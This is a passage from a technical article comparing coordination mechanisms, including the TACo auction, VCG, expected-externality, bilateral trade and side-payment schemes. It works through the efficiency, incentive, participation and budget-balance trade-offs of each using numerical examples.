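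The paper doesn't specify whether the costs in these formulas include the payments, which affects how to read the results. Payments cancel out in asset units but not in the agents' own cost units. In the running example, the plain total under option 2 is 13. After agent 1 pays one unit, the total falls to 12.6, because the unit is worth 0.8 to agent 1 and 1.2 to agent 2. If the optimality gap included payments, TACo's gap in that example would be −3%. The simulations would then mix positive and negative gaps, and a median of 0% would be a coincidence. That median is much easier to explain if the gap excludes payments and TACo chose the cheapest order in at least half of the trials.

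The Gini index probably includes TACo's payments. The egalitarian coordinator picks the fairest of the same 24 orders. If it judges fairness by the Gini index, no method can beat it in any trial just by choosing a different order, so TACo can have a smaller median only if its payments also even out the costs. Payments can have a large effect. In the running example, the payment of one unit lowers the index from 0.192 to 0.119.

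If so, the fairness result is partly due to a difference in what the methods are allowed to do, since the coordinators can only choose an order. If an egalitarian coordinator could also require payments, it could equalize costs completely. The comparison with voting has the same problem, although working without payments is a real feature of voting.

Coarse trading units can explain outliers such as the gap of 20.3%. With four aircraft and a single option in the last cycle, the loss is at most six trading units, which can amount to 20.3% only if the lowest possible total is less than about 30 units. This is most likely when the aircraft are already well spaced and need only small shifts, because each trading unit is then large relative to the total. A fixed trading unit will suit some trials better than others, and the agents stop reducing the unit as soon as they all select the same order.

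Unequal asset valuations could also have caused the gap. If Im and colleagues added up plain costs, TACo was minimizing a different total from the one they measured. Valuations that differ by a factor of 1.21 would be enough to allow a gap that large, even with a tiny trading unit.

Either way, the simulations support the derivation above more than they add to it, because the simulated aircraft always made the prescribed selection. The later air traffic study is also consistent with the derivation, since a single round of TACo did about as well as a cooperative choice from the same list.

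To test what happens if the aircraft run out of time, Im and colleagues also interrupted the auction at the fifth step, after each aircraft had had one chance to select an order. The median optimality gap rose from 0% to 182.7%, so the typical group's cost was nearly three times the lowest possible. The median Gini index rose from 0.181 to 0.449.

Early in the auction, an aircraft has seen at most a few promises, and they are probably too small to change its choice. Most aircraft will name their own favourite, much as they would in a vote, and squared delay costs make the total cost of a bad order very high. The limits on the group's loss and on each agent's cost don't apply to an interrupted auction, because both rely on a completed cycle. Aircraft that may have to stop early would do better to start with a larger trading unit, even though it makes the result less precise.

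## What agents gain by hiding their preferences

TACo's near-efficient choice depends on every agent selecting the option that is best for it at each step. Im and colleagues assume that agents do this, and their model excludes agents who look ahead or try to influence later selections. But costs are private, so nobody can tell whether a selection reflects an agent's real costs or invented ones.

### Bluffing in the trading auction

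Suppose that in the running example the trading unit is 1 and agent 1 goes first. Agent 1 is honest, but agent 2 acts as if option 2 cost it more than it does. While the agents disagree, each selection adds 1 to the sum of agent 1's outstanding promises under option 2 and agent 2's under option 1. Agent 2 gives way on the first of its turns when this sum exceeds the gap it claims between the options. Agent 1 gives way if the sum exceeds its true gap of 7.5. The sum is 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on agent 1's successive turns, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 on agent 2's.

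With its true gap of 1.67, agent 2 holds out at 1 and gives way at 3. The auction ends with a payment of one unit, as before. The table shows what happens when agent 2 claims a larger gap. The costs in the last two columns are in each agent's own units.

| Claimed cost of option 2 | Claimed gap, asset units | Winner | Payment | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (honest) | 1.67 | Option 2 | Agent 1 pays 1 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
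| 12.5 | 4.58 | Option 2 | Agent 1 pays 2 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 6.67 | Option 2 | Agent 1 pays 3 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 19 | 10 | Option 1 | Agent 2 pays 3 | 7.6 | 10.6 |

In the last run, agent 2 still holds out at 7, which raises the sum to 8. Agent 1 now prefers option 1 and selects it, which ends the auction. Agent 2 gets its favourite option but pays three units for it, which leaves it worse off than it would have been under option 2 with no compensation.

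Exaggerating helps agent 2 only up to a point. Any claim between 13 and 15.4 earns it three units, the most it can get here, but a claim just above 15.4 destroys the agreement and leads to option 1. Agent 2 can't tell where that limit is because it doesn't know agent 1's gap, and it can't back down at the last moment because the first concession ends the auction. A successful bluff only moves credits from one agent to the other, but a failed one loses the group 5.83 asset units.

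With a very small trading unit, agent 2 receives about half the gap it claims, up to 3.75 units. At that limit, agent 1's cost equals its average over the two options, and TACo keeps an honest agent from doing much worse than that average.

Agent 1 has no such opportunity if agent 2 is honest. The payment depends on the gap of the agent that gives way, so agent 1 pays one unit whether it claims a gap of 3 or 300. But if agent 1 expects agent 2 to bluff, it may want a reputation for giving way early, because agent 2 would then have to claim less. With a tiny trading unit, the agents can settle on any pair of nearly equal claims between 1.67 and 7.5, with agent 2 claiming slightly less, and neither gains by changing its claim alone. The payments run from 0.83 to 3.75 units, the same range as in multibidding, and the agents again disagree about which payment to settle on.

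Im's description of TACo as incentive compatible is true only of single steps. Over the whole auction, agent 2 can lower its cost from 7.8 to 5.4 by acting on false figures.

### A tax that makes honesty best

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes the temptation to hide preferences by charging each agent for the harm its participation does to the others. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) describes it in three steps. The agents report their preferences, the mechanism picks the best option based on those reports, and each agent pays the difference between what the others could have had without that agent and what they get.

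Write $\hat c_{ij}$ for agent $i$'s reported cost under option $j$ in asset units, and $w$ for the option with the lowest reported total. Agent $i$ pays

$$t_i = \sum_{k \ne i} \hat c_{kw} - \min_j \sum_{k \ne i} \hat c_{kj} .$$

In the running example, the group chooses option 2 when the agents report honestly. Without agent 1, it would choose option 1, which would lower agent 2's cost from 7.5 to 5.83, so agent 1 pays the difference of 1.67. Without agent 2, the choice would still be option 2, so agent 2 pays nothing. Including payments, agent 1's cost is 6.67 and agent 2's is 7.5.

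To see why honesty is a dominant strategy, add agent $i$'s true cost under the winning option to its payment:

$$\Big( c_{iw} + \sum_{k \ne i} \hat c_{kw} \Big) - \min_j \sum_{k \ne i} \hat c_{kj} .$$

Agent $i$ cannot influence the last term, which contains only the other agents' reports. It can affect the part in brackets only by changing which option wins. That part is the group's total cost, calculated from agent $i$'s true cost and the other agents' reported costs. If agent $i$ reports truthfully, the mechanism minimizes this total, so a false report cannot lead to a better option for agent $i$. This holds whatever the others report, but it requires the mechanism to find the exact minimum.

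If agent 2 claims a gap of 10 units, as in its failed bluff, option 1 wins. Agent 2 must then pay the 7.5 units that this outcome costs agent 1, and its full cost rises from 7.5 to 13.33. If it claims a gap of 6.67, option 2 still wins and agent 2 receives nothing for lying.

Agent 2 receives nothing for its honesty either. Agent 1's tax of 1.67 units has to leave the group, because agent 2 could raise the tax if it received the units. By claiming a gap of 7.4, agent 2 would collect 7.4 units.

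If nobody outside the group has a use for the credits, the group's total cost is 14.17 instead of 12.5. This is still better than option 1 and the 15.42 the group could expect from a tied vote. But the tax can exceed the savings from the better choice. If agent 1's gap were only 2 units, choosing option 2 over option 1 would save the group 0.33 units, but the tax would still be 1.67.

VCG also does not stop agents from lying together. If a third agent has the same preferences as agent 2, honest reports still lead to option 2, since agent 1's 7.5 units outweigh the others' combined 3.33. But if agents 2 and 3 both claim to prefer option 1 by 10 units, option 1 wins. It would still win if either of them were absent, so neither pays any tax. Each saves 1.67 units, and agent 1 loses 7.5. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, show that when preferences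 vary smoothly and are rich enough, no efficient mechanism can make honesty best for every agent and also for every group of agents.

### Why the group cannot keep the tax

To return the tax without again tempting agents to hide their preferences, an agent's refund must not depend on its own report. With two agents, each agent's refund can depend only on the other's report.

Four cases are enough to show that this fails. Suppose agent 1 prefers option 2 by either 7.5 units or 1, and agent 2 prefers option 1 by either 1.67 units or 0. The tax always equals the smaller of the two gaps:

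| | Agent 2's gap is 1.67 | Agent 2's gap is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's gap is 7.5 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Agent 1's gap is 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each agent has two possible refunds, one for each report that the other might make. To balance the budget, the two refunds in each cell must add up to the tax there. The top-left and bottom-right cells together contain each of the four refunds once, so the four must add up to 1.67. The other two cells also contain each refund once, but their taxes add up to 1, so no set of refunds can balance the budget in all four cells.

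If agents may have any preferences, no mechanism can be efficient, dominant-strategy incentive compatible and budget balanced in every case. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont established this general result, and Laffont and Maskin also credit Hurwicz and Mark Walker with separate proofs. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, found that in a broad class of problems, any mechanism that agents cannot manipulate misses the optimum for virtually all preferences.

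The tax has to take the VCG form because preferences are assumed to vary freely. Suppose agent 2's gap is 1.67 but agent 1 has to pay only 1.5 to get option 2. If agent 1's gap is 1.6, it will overstate its gap, and the worse option will win. The price therefore has to be exactly 1.67 if agent 1's gap could take any value near 1.67.

If everyone knows that agent 1's gap is always above 5 and agent 2's is always below 3, the group can choose option 2 and have agent 1 pay a fixed 2 units. The agents then have no opportunity to lie, because they don't need to report anything.

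Laffont and Maskin discuss one richer case where balance is also possible. Agents choose the level of a shared good from a continuous range, and each agent's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal level. The tax is then a sum of terms that each involve at most two agents' reports. With three or more agents, the mechanism can pay each term back to an agent whose report does not appear in it. Laffont and Maskin conjecture that this is the only interesting exception. With two agents, no one is left to receive the terms that involve both, and they prove that balance is impossible for smoothly varying preferences.

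A partial refund may still help when a full one is impossible. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) look for truthful mechanisms that keep as much money as possible among the agents, in settings where nobody profits from the payments. One of their examples is assigning take-off slots to airlines.

Suppose four airlines value a slot at 10, 8, 6 and 3. Under VCG, the first airline gets it and pays 8. A simple refund rule gives each airline a quarter of the price the slot would have sold for if that airline had been absent. That price is 6 if either of the two highest bidders is absent and 8 if either of the others is, so the refunds are 1.5, 1.5, 2 and 2. They return 7 of the 8 units paid, and no airline can change its own refund by changing its bid. But the same rule returns nothing in the two-agent example, because if one agent is absent, the other has nobody to harm and would pay no tax.

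### Charging for the average harm

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by requiring only that truthful reporting be best for each agent on average. In their expected-externality mechanism, an agent pays for the average harm its report would do to the others, given what they are likely to want. The payment no longer depends on what the others actually report, so the mechanism can distribute it among them without giving them a reason to lie.

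Suppose that each agent in the running example knows its own preference but not the other's. It considers every value equally likely, from a preference of 10 units for option 1 to a preference of 10 units for option 2. When agent 1 reports that it prefers option 2 by 7.5 units, it overrules agent 2 only if agent 2 prefers option 1 by less than that. The chance of this is 37.5%, and the average harm to agent 2 is then 3.75 units, so agent 1 pays 1.41. In general, an agent that reports a gap of $x$ pays the other

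$$\frac{x}{20} \cdot \frac{x}{2} = \frac{x^2}{40} .$$

Agent 2 reports a gap of 1.67 and pays 0.07. Option 2 wins, agent 1 pays a net 1.34 units, and the full costs are 6.34 and 6.16. The choice is efficient, and no credits leave the group.

Multibidding leads to a net payment of 1.53 in the same case, when each agent bids a third of its gap. But on average over the other agent's possible preferences, an agent with a gap of $x$ expects to pay $x^2/40$ and receive 0.83 under either mechanism. The main difference is that the expected-externality mechanism needs an organizer who knows how likely each preference is, whereas multibidding has fixed rules and leaves the agents to work out their own bids.

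Honesty is best only if an agent's beliefs are right and the other agent is honest too. If agent 1 knew that agent 2's gap was 1.67, it could claim a gap of 2, still get option 2, and pay 0.10 instead of 1.41.

Getting agents to take part is a more serious problem. Suppose option 1 goes ahead unless both agents agree to join. An agent that prefers option 1 by the full 10 units would get it by staying out. If it joins, it pays 2.5 units and expects to receive only 0.83, for an expected loss of 1.67. The other agent would expect to lose as much if it had the same preference, so no fixed payment from one to the other would make joining worthwhile for both. If a coin toss decides the outcome when either agent stays out, both expect to gain by joining, whatever their preferences.

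### A buyer, a seller and the right to refuse

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the participation problem extends beyond one particular design. They consider a seller who owns an object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows only their own value for the object, and the two values are independent and can each fall anywhere in a range. If the two ranges overlap, no mechanism can be efficient, Bayesian incentive compatible and ex interim individually rational without outside money.

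When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, for example, efficient trade gives a buyer with value $v$ the object whenever the seller's value is below $v$, which happens with probability $v$. A buyer with a slightly higher value could claim to have value $v$ and earn more than this buyer, by the difference in their values, whenever trade took place. To keep buyers honest, their expected profit must therefore rise with $v$ at a rate of $v$, which makes it at least $v^2/2$, or 1/6 averaged over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also make an average profit of at least 1/6. The traders together need at least 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to add at least another 1/6.

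The theorem applies to haggling as well as to formal mechanisms. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, the traders could instead report their values to a program that plays their equilibrium strategies for them. A trader who could gain by lying to the program could also have gained by changing strategy in the original game, which an equilibrium rules out. This argument is known as the revelation principle, and it implies that no sequence of offers and counteroffers can avoid the theorem's result. The theorem therefore also applies to TACo if agents act strategically and each can insist on the status quo.

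The best the traders can do in this case is to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The expected gain is then

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} x(1-x)\,dx = \frac{9}{64},$$

or about 84% of the possible 1/6. Trade takes place in only 56% of the cases where it would be worthwhile, but the missed trades are the least valuable ones.

Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a simple game in which a seller and a buyer each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with value $s$ asks for $\frac{2}{3}s + \frac{1}{4}$, and a buyer with value $v$ offers $\frac{2}{3}v + \frac{1}{12}$. If the seller's value is 0.3 and the buyer's is 0.6, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers 0.483, and they trade at 0.467. But if the buyer's value is 0.5, the buyer offers only 0.417, and a trade worth 0.2 falls through because each side tried to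 get a better price.

This result also relies on values that can vary continuously. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's own counterexample, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade, and neither side has a reason to hide its value.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best possible mechanism always achieves at least half of the potential gain when beliefs about the traders' values are independent. They also constructed cases in which it achieves barely more than half. Earlier results had shown only that the guarantee lay between 32% and 74%. The standard example, in which the mechanism achieves 84%, is therefore a relatively favourable case.

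VCG has the same problem from the other direction. In the running example, let option 1 be the status quo and give both agents a veto. Agent 1 still pays the 1.67 units that agent 2 loses under option 2. But agent 1 now saves 7.5 units because agent 2 consents, and the formula pays agent 2 that amount. Each agent ends up 5.83 units better off than under option 1, but the group as a whole has only 5.83 units to gain, so an outsider would have to supply the other 5.83.

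Bergemann and colleagues face this in a scheme for retailers and their suppliers, who have to agree on a delivery plan and can both fall back on the usual orders. The scheme makes the retailer cover the deficit, which leaves it exactly as well off as without the scheme and gives the whole gain to the supplier. The retailer can recover part of the gain by charging the supplier a fixed activity fee. Because the fee doesn't affect which plan is best, the supplier still has no reason to lie. But the supplier will refuse to join if the fee is higher than its gain. The retailer doesn't know that gain, so Bergemann and colleagues suggest finding a suitable fee by trial and error.

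*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of papers showing that trade becomes almost efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A group choosing a single shared outcome usually can't benefit from this, because it can't bring in more agents to compete for the same decision.

### Settling for a fixed price

Making honesty a dominant strategy further reduces the gains from trade. Liu and colleagues cite a result by Hagerty and Rogerson on mechanisms that do this and also balance the budget and never leave a trader worse off. For several broad types of trading rule, every such mechanism amounts to a fixed price, possibly drawn at random in advance, which each trader can accept or refuse. When both traders' values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is 1/2, which achieves 75% of the possible gain, compared with 84% for the best mechanism that is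 truthful only on average.

The two agents could use the same idea. Suppose option 2 goes ahead, with a payment of 2 units from agent 1 to agent 2, if both accept, and otherwise they get option 1. Both accept, because their full costs are 7 and 5.5 instead of 12.5 and 5.83. With a payment of 1 unit, agent 2 would refuse and the group would miss the better option, so whoever sets the payment has to guess the agents' preferences reasonably well.

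A fixed payment makes it easy for agents to see why honesty is best. Economists call a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if the worst result of following the recommended strategy is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. If agent 2 accepts the payment of 2 units, the worst that can happen is that agent 1 refuses and option 1 goes ahead. If agent 2 refuses, option 1 goes ahead anyway, so agent 2 cannot do worse by accepting.

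VCG fails this test. An honest report can leave agent 1 with a full cost of 12.5 if agent 2's gap is larger than agent 1's. An exaggerated report could leave it with a cost of only 5 if agent 2 also wants option 2. Agent 1 can see that honesty is best only by comparing the results separately for each report agent 2 might make, and people may not do this. In laboratory experiments by Shengwu Li, participants were more likely to play their dominant strategy when the mechanism was obviously strategy-proof.

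*Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2026) applies the idea to trading without money. For example, a hospital may want to reassign cases to the doctors who handle them best, but each doctor can insist on keeping their current workload. The hospital could offer one doctor a swap of some types of case for others, offer a second doctor the reverse, and carry out the swap only if both accept. In more general versions, each doctor chooses from a menu of directions in which their workload may change, and the hospital then decides how far to change it in that direction. The menu needs at most one more entry than there are types of case.

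Valenzuela-Stookey proves that within a large class of trading mechanisms, these menus are essentially the only ones that are obviously strategy-proof and give agents a choice. If any Bayesian mechanism can improve on an assignment that ignores the doctors' preferences, one of these menus generally can too, although its improvement may be smaller.

### When both sides own a share

The buyer and seller fail because one of them owns everything at the start, so the seller always wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who jointly own an asset and want it to go to whichever of them values it most. Partners who don't know whether they will end up buying or selling have less reason to overstate or understate their values.

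Take two partners whose values are again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A partner with share $r$ and value $v$ can refuse to trade and keep a share worth $rv$. The hardest partner to satisfy is the one with $v = r$, who on average neither buys nor sells and so must receive at least $r^2$. Honesty requires expected payoffs to rise at a rate of $v$, as before, so the average payoff to this shareholder must be at least $1/6 + r^2/2$. In the hands of the partner who values it most, the asset is worth 2/3 on average. The partners can therefore reach an efficient result exactly when

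$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 \le \frac{2}{3} .$$

The left-hand side is 1/2 when the partners have equal shares, so the condition holds. It rises to 1 with a sole owner, so the condition fails and an efficient result requires a subsidy of 1/6, the same amount that Myerson and Satterthwaite found. An efficient result is possible as long as neither partner owns more than 79%.

Cramton and colleagues also designed a bidding game that achieves this result. When two partners have equal shares, the higher bidder gets the asset and pays the other the difference between their bids. In equilibrium, a partner with value $v$ bids $v^2/2$. If the values are 0.8 and 0.4, the bids are 0.32 and 0.08, and the winner pays 0.24. The loser's half share was worth 0.2 to them, so both gain. But if the loser's value were 0.7 instead, they would receive only 0.075 for a half share worth 0.35. Both partners expect to gain when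 they agree to the game, but one of them may end up worse off. If the shares are unequal, the larger shareholder also receives a side payment before the bidding.

Cramton and colleagues applied this to a proposal by the US Federal Aviation Administration to allocate landing slots by lottery. A lottery creates a sole owner, so the slot may not reach the airline that values it most, even if the winner can resell it. They suggested giving each airline a share in the slot equal to its chance of winning the lottery, then letting the airlines bid for the whole slot.

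When agents choose a shared outcome, the fallback (what happens if they don't all agree) matters in the same way that ownership matters in a trade. If the fallback is option 1, an agent that prefers option 1 is like a seller who already owns the object. If the fallback is a coin toss between two options, the agents are like equal partners. Multibidding with two agents can be efficient, balanced and safe to join because neither agent starts out as the owner. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, whose impossibility result assumes that the seller owns the object.

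Equal shares are not always enough. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* surveys cases where one partner's private information, such as knowledge of a firm's hidden debts, also affects what the asset is worth to the others. Unequal information is then a major obstacle in itself.

People also make mistakes that the theory leaves out. Brown and Velez (2020), in *Empirical bias and efficiency of alpha-auctions*, had 246 students work in pairs to divide items over 40 rounds. The higher bidder got the more valuable item and paid the other student. Both students knew each other's values, which should make this easier than bargaining with private values, and in theory the student with the higher value always wins. The result was efficient 76% of the time when the price was the winner's bid, 72% when it was the average of the two bids, and 66% when it was the loser's bid, compared with 50%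 for choosing at random.

The students made more mistakes when less was at stake. When the price was the winner's bid, the right student won 92% of the time if the values were 120 and 320, but only about two thirds of the time if they were 250 and 290. The pricing rule also affected who benefited. When the right student won, that student kept about 83% of the gain the two had to share if the price was the winner's bid, 58% if it was the average of the bids, and 12% if it was the loser's bid. Equilibrium theory alone predicts no difference between charging the winner's bid and charging the loser's. Averaging the bids divided the gain most evenly but produced slightly fewer efficient results than charging the winner's bid.

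### The mechanisms side by side

The table compares the mechanisms on the four criteria. It lists the bidding games as not incentive compatible, even where the equilibrium is efficient, because participants do best by shading or adjusting their bids. For individual rationality, it also gives the fallback.

| Mechanism | Efficient | Incentive compatible | Individually rational | Budget balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
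| Multibidding | Yes, if agents know each other's costs; otherwise for two agents with symmetric beliefs | No | Yes, compared with not bidding | Yes |
| TACo | Nearly, if agents act on their true costs | No | Nearly, compared with a random option | Yes |
| VCG | Yes | Dominant-strategy | Yes, compared with letting the others choose | No: a surplus, or a deficit if agents have a veto |
| Expected externality | Yes | Bayesian | In the two-agent example, yes with a coin toss as fallback, no if either agent can insist on option 1 | Yes |
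| Fixed payment | Only if both agents accept whenever the change is worthwhile | Dominant-strategy, and obviously so | Yes, compared with the status quo | Yes |
| Naming prices and trading at the midpoint | No: 84% of the possible gain with uniform values | No | Yes, compared with not trading | Yes |
| Bidding between partners | Yes, if no partner's share is too large | No | On average, compared with keeping one's share | Yes |

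## Payments promised before the game is played

Most of the mechanisms so far give the agents a new procedure for reaching a decision, such as bidding, reporting costs or taking turns. Agents who can make enforceable promises can instead keep the original game and promise each other payments that depend on what each of them does in it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this might work. In this game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, use a version in which two players can each contribute one unit to a shared good. Contributing costs a player 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth 3. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

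| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Player 1 does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 if the other contributes. If both contribute, the payments cancel, and each still gets 2. If only one contributes, that player gets 1 instead of −1, and the other gets 2 instead of 4. Contributing is never worse than not contributing, so both players contributing is now a Nash equilibrium.

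This fits an idea economists trace to Ronald Coase, that people who harm or benefit one another should be able to bargain their way to an efficient outcome if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

### Why free promises can backfire

Jackson and Wilkie (2005) asked whether players would choose such promises. In their model, all players first announce at the same time how much they will pay each other under every combination of actions. The promises are public and binding. The players then choose their actions. Everyone knows everyone's payoffs, and making a promise costs nothing.

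The two promises above are not an equilibrium of this larger game. Suppose player 2 still promises 2 for player 1's contribution, but player 1 now promises player 2 1.1 for each contribution by *either* player, including its own. The payoffs become:

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Player 1 does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

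Player 1 has committed itself to not contributing, because its promise to pay if it contributes makes contributing the worse choice whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can see this and contributes anyway, because it then gets 0.1 rather than nothing. Player 1 gets 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3.

Jackson and Wilkie work out which outcomes can last by calculating each player's solo payoff, the amount the player could secure if nobody else could make promises. With two players, an outcome can last only if it gives each of them at least their solo payoff, because a player can always cancel the other's promises by promising the same amounts back, then add new promises. In the shared-good game, a player can pay the other just over 1 to contribute and keep almost 3. The two solo payoffs add up to 6, but the players can get at most 4 between them, so no pair of definite promises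 is stable. In equilibrium, the players randomize over their promises, and the result is inefficient.

Small changes in the payoffs can reverse this result. Suppose each player gets 3 when both contribute and 1 when neither does, and when only one contributes, the contributor gets 0 and the other gets 4. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but each player's solo payoff is now 3, the same as the payoff from cooperating, so promises can support cooperation.

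Promises can also destroy an efficient equilibrium. Suppose again that the agents in the running example each bear a cost of 20 asset units if they plan for different options. Both planning for option 2 is an equilibrium, with a cost of 5 for agent 1 and 7.5 for agent 2. Agent 2 could promise agent 1 a payment of 13 units if agent 2 itself plans for option 2. Agent 2 would then plan for option 1 whatever agent 1 did, so agent 1 would do best to plan for option 1 too. Agent 2's cost would fall to 5.83, and it would not have to make the payment.

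Agent 1 could commit itself to option 2 in the same way by promising 8 units. Each agent can therefore secure its favourite if it alone can make promises, but no outcome gives both agents their favourite. If both make these promises at once, agent 1 plans for option 2, agent 2 plans for option 1, and together they bear 40 units.

### When efficiency returns

Promises work well when only one party's action affects the other. In Coase's example, a steel mill harms a laundry. The laundry can compensate the mill for cutting its output to the efficient level. The mill has no reason to manipulate the laundry with promises of its own, because the laundry's actions don't affect it.

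A third party can also restore efficiency. Suppose a player commits to avoiding an action by promising each of the others a large sum if it takes that action. If there is only one other player, that player can cancel the commitment by promising to return the money. With two others, either of them would have to return both sums to cancel it after receiving only one, which is too expensive. The third party doesn't need to play in the original game and can just hold a deposit.

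Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as some Nash equilibrium of the original game, but that every original equilibrium, including the bad ones, also remains an equilibrium. With a third party, the agents in the running example could safely plan for option 2, but they could also get stuck on option 1. If all the players but one can coordinate their promises, they can again cancel the remaining player's commitments.

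Jackson and Wilkie argue that having players take turns making promises would make little difference, because anyone who can respond can still claim a solo payoff. *Alternate contracts for side payments*, however, finds that alternating offers between two players allow more of a certain type of efficiency than simultaneous offers. According to *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012), the economists Ellingsen and Paltseva add a consent requirement, letting players propose contracts that the others can sign or reject.

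### Small promises over many rounds

Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, limit how much players can promise at once. In each round, every player promises payments for each possible outcome, up to a fixed cap. The promises are binding and add to those from earlier rounds. The players then vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, everyone plays the game with the promises made so far.

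In one example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get nothing. If they choose differently, each loses 2. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3. Without promised payments, player 2 always prefers A, so both choose A and miss the combined gain of 7 from both choosing B.

If player 1 could promise any amount in a single round, it could commit itself to B and offer player 2 just over 1 for choosing B too. Player 2 would accept, since it would lose almost 2 by choosing B and 2 if their choices didn't match, but it would have been better off if nobody could make promises.

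With a cap of 1 per round, player 1 can instead add one unit to its promise in each of six rounds, which changes the payoffs when both choose B from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3. Player 1 might prefer to stop after two rounds, when the payoffs are 8 and −1 and both choosing B is already an equilibrium. But both choosing A is also an equilibrium, and the players' strategy is to switch to A if anyone departs from the plan, which would leave player 1 with nothing. Player 1 can't remove this threat with one last promise, because the cap is too small to make leaving A worthwhile.

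The main theorem extends this to any finite game with a Nash equilibrium that is robust to small changes in payoffs. Geffner and colleagues prove that if a division of the greatest possible total gives every player strictly more than this equilibrium does, then for some cap, a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the promising game leads to that division.

The robustness condition, called non-degeneracy, has two parts. The equations that make players indifferent between the actions they use must uniquely determine the probabilities of those actions, and every unused action must be strictly worse. The condition fails in an example where two players each get 5 in equilibrium but could switch to another action without lowering their own payoff. Player 1 can break these ties by promising a tiny payment and force an outcome that gives it 9 and player 2 only 2, although a different outcome would give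 them 6 each.

A second theorem covers players who can promise only to destroy some of their own payoff, not to pay others. They can still reach any outcome that everyone strictly prefers to the original equilibrium. Nobody actually destroys anything, because the promises apply only to outcomes the players avoid.

Both theorems show that a good equilibrium exists, but neither determines which one the players should choose. In the running example, if the threat is that both agents will plan for option 1, the theorem allows agent 1 to pay agent 2 any amount between 1.67 and 7.5 units. If the threat is the mixed equilibrium, where the agents expect costs of 15 and 13.36, agent 1 can pay agent 2 up to 10 units, or agent 2 can pay agent 1 up to 5.86.

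Geffner and colleagues compare this choice to Battle of the Sexes and suggest agreeing in advance on a rule, such as splitting the gain equally. In the running example, agent 1 would then pay 4.58 units under the first threat and 2.07 under the second.

The players also need to know each other's payoffs to plan their promises, check that the threat still works after each round, and work out what to do if someone departs from the plan. Geffner and colleagues leave private information as an open question. They also give no practical way to choose the cap, and a smaller cap means more rounds. The paper is purely theoretical, so it is unclear whether real players would follow such a plan.

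### Unanimous consent and the default

In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, Kavner (2026) ties promised payments to shared options instead of individual actions. Agents first promise each other payments that depend on which option wins, then vote. Under the consensus rule, an option wins only if every agent ranks it first. Otherwise, the group gets a fixed default.

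In Kavner's example, five agents choose between the default and one alternative. The numbers are values, so higher is better.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Alternative | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Payment received | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Alternative with payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

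Agent 5 promises 4 units in total if the alternative wins, which brings agents 1, 3 and 4 up to exactly what the default would give them. Agent 2 is already indifferent and receives nothing. All five can now vote for the alternative, with ties going in its favour, and agent 5 keeps the whole gain of 4.

This is an individually rational strong Nash equilibrium. "Strong" means that no group of agents can change its promises and votes so that at least one member gains and none loses. Kavner assumes that agents outside the group respond by voting for whatever is then best for them. "Individually rational" means that no agent does worse than under honest voting without promises.

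Kavner proves that such an equilibrium always exists under the consensus rule and always selects an option with the greatest total value. An algorithm constructs one in time proportional to the number of agents times the number of options. It starts from the default and works up through the options with higher total value. At each step, the agents who would gain from moving up together pay those who would lose just enough to cover their losses.

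The default therefore determines who has to pay. If agent 1 in the example received 5 units of value under the alternative, agent 5 could take back almost one unit without losing agent 1's vote. An agreement that allows this isn't stable. When there is only one alternative, agents who prefer the default get just enough to give it up, and the others keep the gain.

If option 1 is the default in the running example, agent 1 pays agent 2 1.67 units. Agent 1 would pay the same amount in Price & Choose if it set the prices and agent 2 could fall back on option 1. If option 2 is the default, nobody pays. If the default is a coin toss, the algorithm sets the payment at 0.83. Agent 2 must also promise to pay agent 1 enough under option 1 that agent 2 no longer prefers that option.

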